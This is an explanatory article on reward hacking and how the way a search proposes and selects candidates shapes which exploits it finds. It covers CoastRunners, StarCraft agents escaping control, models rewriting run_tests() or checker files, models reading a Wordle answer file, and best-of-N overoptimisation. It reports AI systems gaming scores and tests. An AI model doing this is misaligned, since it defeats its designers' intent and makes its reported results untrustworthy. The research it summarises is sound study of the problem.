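# How the Way an AI System Searches Affects Which Unintended Solutions It Finds

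## Measured scores, exploits and the parts of a search

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an AI system earns a high score in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. Most AI systems come from some kind of search, in which a program tries many behaviours, scores each one with a scoring rule, and keeps or strengthens those that score well. The scoring rule approximates something the designers care about but cannot easily compute, and the approximation is rarely perfect.

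The intended objective is what the designers want the system to achieve. The measured score is the number the search maximises, such as points in a game, the share of software tests a program passes, or the approval of a human judge. An exploit, or unintended solution, has a high measured score but fails the intended objective. Reward hacking means finding and using an exploit.

Programs search in very different ways, but it is much less clear how the choice of method affects which exploits they find, or how often. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Finds A Way* that more capable search algorithms may uncover exploits that earlier methods missed. They also point out that quite different methods keep finding similar exploits. Both claims can be true, and testing either one requires knowing which part of a search is responsible for the exploits it finds.

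### The CoastRunners boat

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

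The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average about 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

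A boat that circles can outscore one that races, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every target is worth the same, and a racing boat hits each one on its route once and stops scoring at the finish line. A circling boat that hits three targets per lap of *p* seconds makes about 3*T*/*p* hits in a game of *T* seconds. It outscores the racing boat once it makes more hits than there are targets on the course.

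DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, described the target points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Designers use shaping rewards because a system may reach a distant goal too rarely to learn from it. In the dungeon game NetHack, for instance, a beginner so rarely completes the game that a system rewarded only for completion would have nothing to learn from.

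Some shaping rewards are safe. Designers can assign every state of the game a number Φ, called a potential, and reward only the change in Φ from one moment to the next. Without discounting for delay, the rewards along any route then add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so a circle that returns to its starting state earns zero. CoastRunners instead rewards the hits themselves. Each lap of the lagoon scores three hits, which changes the best available strategy from racing to circling.

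The 20 percent figure measures how well the exploit scored in one game. OpenAI didn't report how many training runs ended some other way, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often a learning agent finds the lagoon.

### Flaws in the score and flaws in the environment

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking by where the flaw lies. It may lie in the score, so that the system earns points for the wrong thing while staying within the rules. It may also lie in the environment (the simulator, game or machine in which the system acts), which can have a bug or lack a constraint that everybody took for granted, even when the score is reasonable. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) makes nearly the same distinction between badly specified scores and exploited bugs.

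The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge produced a case of each. In this benchmark, teams of learning agents fight small battles, with each agent controlling one unit. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units' shields as well as their health, but the shields of Protoss units regenerate. The agents learned to exploit this flaw in the score by leaving Protoss units alive, waiting for their shields to recover and damaging them again.

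The other case arose in early experiments without such intermediate rewards, and the flaw was in the environment, not the score. Rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was on course until they looked at the behaviour. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in game AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and fought the battle for them.

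The two categories overlap because the same behaviour can fall into either one, depending on how it is repaired. The benchmark's designers altered the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the designers had instead deducted points for the handover, the case would have counted as a flaw in the score. In a hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI, the hiding team learned to grab a wall and run away behind it for ever across an unbounded playing field. The researchers fenced the field and also penalised leaving it, so the case fits both categories.

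In CoastRunners, too, giving points for targets rewards circling only if the targets reappear and the course has a place where a boat can reach several of them in one loop. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the layout had been slightly different or there had been no lagoon.

An exploit therefore depends on both the score and the environment. Different games have different exploits, so if two searches are run on different games, any difference in the exploits they find may come entirely from the games.

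### Propose, score, select

Every search discussed here repeatedly proposes candidates, such as programs, robot bodies or sequences of actions, then scores them and selects some. The selection usually affects what the search proposes next. A search's proposal distribution gives the probability that it generates each candidate. Its selection rule determines which candidates it keeps, copies or reinforces.

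Round *t* of the loop draws candidates *x* from a distribution *q*ₜ, computes the measured score *S*(*x*) for each, and uses the results to form *q*ₜ₊₁. The loop never uses the intended objective, *V*(*x*), so it treats a candidate with high *S* and low *V* exactly as it would treat a real success with the same score.

The score and the environment determine which exploits exist. The kind of search may matter through the proposal distribution and the selection rule. The proposal distribution determines which exploits the search is likely to encounter, and the selection rule determines how strongly it responds to them.

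Random exploration generates candidates by chance, regardless of how earlier ones scored. Selection may consist only of keeping the best result so far. One variant keeps candidates that are unlike any tried before, so it selects by a measure of novelty instead of the task score.

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained proposes the solutions. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it follows this policy to make complete attempts at the task, called rollouts. After a batch of rollouts, an update makes the actions that led to high reward more probable, so selection changes the proposal distribution directly. The CoastRunners agent learned this way.

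Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and proposes new ones by copying old ones with small random changes, sometimes combining two parents. The measured score is called fitness in this field, and candidates with higher fitness leave more offspring. Lehman and colleagues also describe an open-ended form with no explicit fitness function, in which digital organisms compete for processor time or memory and those that replicate persist.

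A planner needs a model of the environment, either exact rules, as in a board game, or a neural network trained to predict what happens next. The planner proposes sequences of actions, runs them through the model and picks the sequence with the best predicted score. If the model is learned, its prediction errors are another possible source of exploits.

In the newest arrangement, a language model writes the candidates, usually as computer code. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the code, and the search gives high-scoring programs back to the model to rework. Google DeepMind's FunSearch works this way and found new solutions to a long-studied problem in combinatorics. A system's prior is what its earlier training makes it likely to try first. A model trained on a large share of the internet's text and code has a far richer prior than a random mutation does. Such a prior can also guide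 a reinforcement learner without the model writing any candidates, as in experiments with Minecraft and NetHack.

Real systems mix these types freely, which causes trouble as soon as anybody tries to count cases by type.

### The case collections

Much of the evidence on exploits consists of collected anecdotes. For their 2018 paper, Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. They call this a "greatest hits" collection. Only part of it concerns exploits, since two of its four groups contain solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations or resembled something in nature.

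Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a list of examples of specification gaming. She draws on earlier lists and papers and takes submissions through a public form. The list is meant for clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor.

The August 2026 paper by Dharna and colleagues is a sequel to the 2018 collection and extends it to machine learning in general. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Scientists recounted 16 first-hand for the paper, and the rest come from publications, interviews and blog posts. It mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will resort to manipulation. Twelve of the 26 anecdotes are listed under reward hacking, and four describe unexpectedly strong play, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo.

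One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of search can find exploits, and the collections include such cases for evolution, reinforcement learning, learned models and language models. Some cases are nearly the same across methods. Evolution produced tall creatures that covered ground by falling over, and reinforcement learning later produced an agent with very long legs that did much the same. Dharna and colleagues conclude from such pairs that reward hacking is not specific to any one algorithm. The cases support that conclusion, but they don't show how often each type of search finds exploits.

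Krakovna's list shows why. A copy with entries up to 2023 gives the type of system involved in each case. It circulates under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which is properly the name of a different problem. Its 69 entries divide by system type as follows.

| Type given in the list | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary and genetic algorithms, evolved creatures and organisms | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24 |
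| Language model | 7 |
| Reward modelling (a learned imitation of human judgement supplies the score) | 5 |
| PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games | 3 |
| Other or unknown | 4 |

Evolution and reinforcement learning have nearly the same number of entries, 26 and 24, but these counts don't measure how often each type of search produces exploits. The expected number of entries for a type of search is *N* × *p* × *r*, where *N* is the number of runs people have made with it, *p* is the chance that a run ends in an exploit, and *r* is the chance that somebody notices the exploit, writes it up and gets it onto the list. The list gives only the product. If researchers had made ten times as many runs with reinforcement learning as with evolution, and were equally likely to report an exploit from either, an evolutionary run would be about eleven times as likely to end in an exploit. If the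 ratio of runs were reversed, a reinforcement learning run would be about nine times as likely to end in one.

Nobody knows *N*, because researchers do not submit runs that worked as intended, such as one in which a simulated robot learned to walk. No register of such runs exists.

*r* almost certainly differs between fields. An older copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has one column for each case's authors and another for the person or paper that supplied it. Based on both columns, 13 of the 26 evolutionary entries trace back to Lehman and colleagues. So half the entries in the largest row are there at least partly because of one call for anecdotes among people who work on digital evolution. Nobody had made a comparable appeal to reinforcement learning researchers by 2023.

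Exploits also go unrecorded. Lehman and colleagues report that when an experiment surprises researchers, they usually fix the bug, refocus the experiment and publish something else, and the story survives as talk among colleagues. The cases that get retold are presumably the funny or striking ones. An exploit that nobody notices cannot be listed at all, and the StarCraft researchers noticed theirs only because they watched the agents' behavior as well as the reward curve.

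Another weakness is that the type labels describe the system more than the search. The list has no label for planning or random exploration, and it puts planning cases under reinforcement learning. It also puts an agent that learned to play Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game under reinforcement learning, although an evolutionary algorithm trained it. Two of the seven language-model entries are conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot misled or threatened a user. None of the seven involves a loop like FunSearch's, which gives high-scoring programs back to the model to rework.

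Researchers also can't pool the three collections to get a bigger sample, because the collections overlap. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both papers, Krakovna co-wrote the later one, and at least six of its 26 anecdotes, including CoastRunners, were already on her list. To estimate *p*, researchers need to run several searches against the same score in the same environment and count every run, including those that find nothing unusual.

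## Finding an exploit and reinforcing it

Before an exploit can take over a search, the search has to draw it from its proposal distribution at least once, which is called discovery. The selection rule may then increase the exploit's share of behaviour, which is called amplification. A search can discover an exploit without amplifying it. Best-of-N sampling, for example, draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score, but it doesn't make the model more likely to produce that answer again.

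### The chance of at least one discovery

Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of producing a given exploit, and the attempts are independent. All *N* attempts miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each rollout has a probability *p* = 0.001 of finding the exploit, the chance of finding it at least once is 1.6 percent in 16 rollouts and 6.2 percent in 64. When *Np* is small, where *N* is the number of rollouts, the chance is close to *Np*, so quadrupling the rollouts nearly quadruples the chance. Reaching a 50 percent chance takes 693 rollouts.

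A typical training step uses 16 rollouts for each prompt, so a step with 16 prompts makes 256 attempts and has a 23 percent chance of finding the exploit. After 20 steps the chance is above 99 percent. An exploit that testers would probably miss in a sample of a few hundred answers is therefore almost certain to turn up early in training. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant. In practice *p* differs between prompts and changes as the model learns, and if it is zero, no number of attempts will find the exploit.

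*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark, trains Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the code, and a flaw lets the model write that function itself. Nobody tells the model about the flaw. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of answers, or about one attempt every four or five steps at 256 rollouts per step. Every unaided run observed was hacking within about 80 to 100 steps, meaning that a step had more hacking rollouts than correct ones. At the starting rate, 80 steps would have produced only about 18 attempts. The model therefore probably found the exploit early, and most of the time went into reinforcing it, although some of those early attempts may have failed and earned no reward.

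### Why one success can count for so much

Many recent experiments train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of *G* rollouts. To compute each rollout's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly the update makes that rollout more or less likely.

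Take rewards of 0 or 1 and a group with a single success. The average reward is 1/*G*, and the standard deviation is √((1/*G*)(1 − 1/*G*)). The advantage of the success is

(1 − 1/*G*) / √((1/*G*)(1 − 1/*G*)) = √(*G* − 1).

A single success has an advantage of 3.9 among 16 rollouts and 7.9 among 64. If the advantage were not divided by the standard deviation, it would be just under 1 in both cases. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows more generally that when a share *p* of answers succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as successes become rarer.

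The model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, because every advantage is then zero. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of *G* rollouts contains both successes and failures as 1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ, which is roughly *Gp* when the success rate *p* is small. Larger groups are therefore more likely to contain a rare exploit, and they give it a larger advantage when they do. Averaging the update over the group dilutes a lone success, but the expected push towards the exploit is still about twice as strong with 64 rollouts as with 16. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that this expected push scales with √(*p*(1 − *p*)) if the group is large enough to estimate *p* well, so an exploit that is a hundred times rarer still gets about a tenth of the push.

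An exploit's advantage also depends on how many other rollouts in its group earn the reward. If eight of the other 15 rollouts solve the problem honestly, the exploit's advantage drops from 3.9 to 0.9. Exploits should therefore spread more easily on problems the model rarely solves.

### Which exploit takes over first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this directly by training a small model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers matched any of 14 known patterns of this kind. To get exploits, the researchers first planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on data in which each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. Three runs from a model without planted patterns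 showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

They then multiplied how often the model produced a pattern by how often the judge accepted it to get the pattern's exposure. The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of 36 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six of those runs, and the pattern that the model produced most often in only two. Onset, the training step at which an exploit first reaches a stated share of behaviour, came about twice as early when exposure was twice as high. An exploit typically took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded answers.

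All 12 of these runs used hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight tries before training. On easy problems the judges accepted the same share of exploits, but the advantage of each accepted exploit was only about 1/2.6 as large, and none spread. The evidence comes from one small model with planted habits, so we can infer little from it about how often exploits arise by themselves. It is much better evidence of which exploit becomes dominant when the model can find several.

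In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first exploit. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often has a positive advantage. How often the model produces a pattern therefore matters most at the start, and how often the judge accepts it matters more later.

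Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish how soon a model finds a flaw from how fast it then exploits it. They gave a judge an artificial preference, such as for certain words or for answers that praise themselves, and trained Qwen3-4B against it in eight settings. Hacking emerged in six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478. The researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was too rare in the other two. Hacking started earlier when the favoured feature tended to appear in answers that were already good, presumably because training reinforced both together.

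After onset, the exploit spread quickly in every setting except one, where the judge favoured a rigid output format. When explicitly asked to use that format, the model succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. An exploit that is hard to carry out seems to spread slowly even after the model has found it. But Wang and colleagues use onset to measure how soon a flaw is found, and onset already includes some amplification.

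### SimHack: forecasting the onset

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a Google Research project, has the largest set of training runs. Its 325 runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU hours. They used two sizes of Qwen3 model on medium and hard programming problems, with 33 recipes. A recipe is the starting model, the order of the prompts, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. Onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

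The environments have two loopholes. In 305 of the runs, the model can write its own run_tests() function, as in the Steering benchmark. In the other 20, the prompt shows a few example tests and the score accepts code that passes only those, so the model can memorise the answers. For these 20 runs, Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the hidden tests. This excludes genuine but faulty attempts that happen to pass the examples. Early in training, such attempts were fairly common and blatant memorisation was much rarer, but memorisation eventually took over.

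The simulator leaves out the neural network altogether. For each prompt it stores three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else, which it estimates from the untrained model's rollouts. In each simulated step it draws as many outcomes as the recipe has rollouts. It weights each outcome by its reward relative to the other outcomes on the same prompt, as GRPO does. Then it shifts the log-odds of correct answers and hacks on every prompt, including prompts that were not in the batch. In simplified form, the accumulated shift Δ changes by

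Δₜ₊₁ = (1 + η*A*)Δₜ + η*b*,

where η is the learning rate and *A* and *b* depend on the outcomes just drawn. *A* speeds up or slows down a shift that is already under way. *b* starts a new one, and so allows a rewarded hack on one problem to make hacks likelier on others. Deng and colleagues estimate both effects from a few real runs. Because the outcomes are random draws, a rare hack may turn up early in one simulation and late in another, and repeated simulations give a range of onsets.

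The simulator, fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the median onset for eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3 percent. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 percent, which shows how much onset varies by luck alone. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, has zero error by both methods, presumably because hardly any of its runs reached half, and the onset then defaults to the final step. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

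Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach a hacking rate of one half, so the initial rate did not determine the onset. More rollouts per prompt could make the onset earlier. This fits the arithmetic above, but each step kept 16 prompts, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt also raised the total from 256 to 1,024 rollouts per step. An onset at an earlier step may still have taken more rollouts overall.

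Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates the hard problems late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks. They also designed several orderings to delay hacking, picked the four that did best in simulation, and trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four baseline orderings, and the share of correct, honest answers before it began was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. The easy-first ordering is one of those baselines, so the gain over a random order alone may be smaller. Still, changing only the order greatly changed when hacking began, with the same model, problems and loophole.

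### How much the starting rate matters

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, found the starting rate more informative. The company asked a model with about a billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word, which was different in each run.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contain it |
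|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Above a rate of about 1 percent, each doubling of the starting rate saved roughly three to five steps. Steady exponential growth would produce this pattern, since a word that starts at half the rate needs one more doubling. Below 1 percent, Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flatter, with the early search taking most of the time. But at the very bottom of the table the relationship looks steeper, since halving the rate from 0.31 to 0.16 percent added more than 55 steps. A batch of 128 stories contains "midnight" about twice on average but "Tuesday" only once in five batches, so waiting for a success probably does matter at the lowest rates. Those rates are also uncertain. All six rates match whole numbers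 of stories out of 640, which would mean that the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story.

"Tuesday" had still reached 47.7 percent by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to spread as long as the model sometimes produces it. Testing six words in one small model can't establish that in general, but it shows that an exploit can spread even from a rate well under 1 percent.

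The two studies disagree less than it seems. Prime Intellect changed only the word, and every use of it earned the reward. Deng and colleagues compared different starting models across hundreds of problems and counted failed attempts to tamper with the tests as hacks. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that the rate of rewarded exploits is the better predictor.

Prime Intellect also found that the task itself had a large effect on how quickly the model learned the exploit. In another experiment, the hidden word was "silver" and the model had to meet a set of writing rules. With the same prompt and the same hidden reward, half of the answers contained "silver" by step 38 when the model got credit only for meeting every rule, which it almost never did. This took 77 steps when the model got partial credit and could improve gradually. Tasks that the model had already mastered took 47 and 51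 steps. When the honest task is too hard or already solved, it gives no useful signal, so training has little to reinforce besides the exploit.

### Loopholes that training misses

Models do not always learn to use an available exploit during training. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Changing the training method and settings didn't speed up the learning.

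Yet a smaller model from the same family found the run_tests() loophole in every run. One likely reason is that rewriting run_tests() works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same behaviour. When 26 exploits are spread over the problems, an exploit that works on one problem may not work on the next. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't easily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another, which would correspond to a small *b* in SimHack.

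*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when models are given examples of an exploit instead of having to discover it themselves. The models had to reach a target number by arithmetic, but they could also edit the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then took models that had stayed honest and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. After that, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90 percent during training. Several of the models had therefore stayed honest because they hadn't discovered the exploit. This doesn't explain every case, since two smaller models stayed below 20 percent even after fine-tuning and Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

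The examples may also have affected which exploit the models used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without examples, changed the target number to one it could reach. The comparison is only suggestive because the models also differ in size. Still, it fits the idea that a search amplifies whichever exploit it happens to try.

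### Repetition without training

A model can also repeat an exploit without any change to its weights, because what worked is still in its memory. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) planted exploits in text games so that software could detect their use. In one experiment, models played Wordle, a word-guessing game, ten times in a row with memory of earlier games. A file elsewhere on the computer contained the answer, and reading it counted as a hack.

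Three of the five models hacked: GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each played 20 sequences of ten games. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before their first hack. Once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again in later games. This may be partly because a model that has read the file knows where to look, so a search that took several games the first time takes a single command afterwards.

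The other two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in these sequences. In a separate test, they read the answer file every time the prompt told them where it was, but never when they had to list the contents of their own folder to find it, so reluctance does not explain why they didn't hack in the sequences. The other three models hacked less and less as the researchers hid the file more deeply. A low hacking rate can thus mean that a model did not look for the exploit, and the rate may rise if the exploit becomes easier to find.

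### Five ways to measure the result

The studies above measure different things, and so do most comparisons between kinds of search.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Rate per attempt | Share of all rollouts or candidates that are exploits |
| Share of runs affected | Share of complete searches in which an exploit appears or takes over |
| Onset | Training step at which an exploit first reaches a stated share of behaviour |
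| Recall of known loopholes | Share of the loopholes known to exist that the search finds |
| Gap to a held-out check | Measured score minus the score on a test of the intended objective that the search never sees |

The rate per attempt, the share of runs affected and recall can differ widely for the same experiment. Suppose researchers plant 20 loopholes and run ten searches of 1,000 attempts each. Nine searches use no loopholes, and the tenth uses one loophole 900 times. The rate per attempt is 9 percent, the share of runs affected is 10 percent and recall is 5 percent. A method that tried each of the 20 loopholes only once would have a recall of 100 percent and a rate per attempt close to zero. Recall therefore mainly measures discovery, while a high rate per attempt usually requires amplification too.

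The share of runs affected depends on how long each run lasts. Roth and colleagues count sequences of games with at least one hack instead of runs. The measured onset of hacking depends heavily on the threshold. Deng and colleagues wait until half of the rollouts hack, while Lyu and colleagues require only a rise of five percentage points that holds for two evaluations in a row. Onset steps can't be compared between these two studies, especially since a step may contain 128 rollouts or 1,024.

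Measuring recall requires a list of loopholes, which usually means that somebody planted them. EleutherAI fine-tuned two larger models on half of its exploit types and tested them on the rest. Both found about 35 percent of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen3 32B did so in fewer than 5 percent, so recall also depends on whether the model is told to look for exploits.

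Comparing training scores with a held-out check doesn't require a list of known exploits, so it can reveal ones that nobody expected. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the gap between the two every 20 training steps by having the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers. If the training judge is always too generous by the same amount, the gap stays constant, so the warning sign is a gap that widens during training. Even a widening gap may not come from an exploit. EleutherAI found that many of the gaps in its runs came from programs that were real attempts at the task but had bugs that the tests were too weak to catch.

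## More search with the same proposals

The simplest way to search harder is to draw more candidates from the same proposal distribution. Best-of-N sampling does only this, so N determines the amount of search. A larger pool is more likely to contain an exploit and also more likely to contain an excellent legitimate answer, and best-of-N returns whichever scores higher.

### How far best-of-N moves from the starting model

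KL divergence measures how far the returned answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the average, over the answers the search returns, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-N it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The derivation uses *u*, the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, *u* has density N*u*ᴺ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The log of this ratio is log N + (N − 1) log *u*. Under the new density, log *u* averages −1/N, so the average of the log ratio is the formula above.

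The KL divergence is 1.8 nats for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Once N is large, each tenfold increase adds only about 2.3 nats.

The formula is exact if no two answers have the same score and every answer has a negligible probability. Otherwise it is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Many papers had treated it as an equality before *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this. The paper's counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a score that favours 1. As N grows, best-of-N returns 1 almost every time, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when N²δ is far below 1, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. For N = 1,000, that probability must be far below one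 in a million.

### True quality rises, then falls

The classic experiment on the amount of search is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They tested how the real quality of answers changes under optimisation against a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then used best-of-N and reinforcement learning to find answers with high proxy scores, and used the gold score as a held-out check on quality.

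With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score over the starting model with two curves:

- best-of-N: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α describes the early gains and β how quickly further optimisation erodes them. Each method has its own values, which also depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks.

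| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right for very small changes, since its slope is infinite at *d* = 0. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

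Larger proxies had a smaller β, so more optimisation was possible before quality fell. Answers from models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked in quality at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In this experiment, a more capable proposer didn't exploit the proxy more, although comparing two sizes gives only limited evidence.

The curves are averages, and results for single questions can differ from them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge". Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 chose a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, so the gold model is evidently an imperfect judge too. If it shares a flaw with the proxy, exploiting that flaw raises both scores and looks like an improvement in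 the experiment.

### Equal KL divergence, unequal exploitation

The gold score rose and then fell at much larger KL divergences in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N. In best-of-N, the KL divergence grows with log N. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, they performed much more similarly, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

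KL divergence includes every change in behaviour, even changes that affect neither score. Suppose an exploit makes up 0.1 percent of a model's answers and outscores everything else. A search that raises its share to 50 percent while keeping the other answers in their old proportions has a KL divergence of 2.8 nats. Best-of-N reaches the same share at N = 693, where the formula gives 5.5 nats, because it also shifts the remaining answers towards higher scores. Since two searches can exploit equally often and still differ this much, KL divergence is a reasonable measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing different methods.

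### When more samples make the result worse

A longer search can still improve quality when the score is inaccurate. Suppose the measured score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is then a fixed fraction of the gain in score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. If quality and noise have equal variance, the expected gain in quality is half the gain in score, no matter how large N is. Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers.

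Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both are normally distributed. The highest of *n* scores is about μ + σ√(2 log *n*). With few samples the higher mean matters most, and with many samples the wider spread does. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls, with the turn at around

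*n** = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Because of the exponent, *n** is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.5, *n** is about 7 samples. If the wider spread is 1.25 instead, *n** is about 3,000. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the wider spread, so the conditions for a decline seem to be common. A rule that estimates *n** from the scores alone and stops sampling there improved accuracy on the datasets where best-of-N was declining.

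For scores in general, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

*C*/N + ε√N.

*C* is larger when the model rarely produces the answers that the comparison policy favours, and ε is the typical error of the score on the model's own answers. The first term shrinks as N grows because good answers are more likely to turn up. The second grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, including answers that the score badly overrates. The N that balances the two terms is proportional to ε^(−2/3), so cutting the error to an eighth allows about four times as many samples. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N loses about ε√N. Those are worst cases, and the loss will be smaller with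 many real scores.

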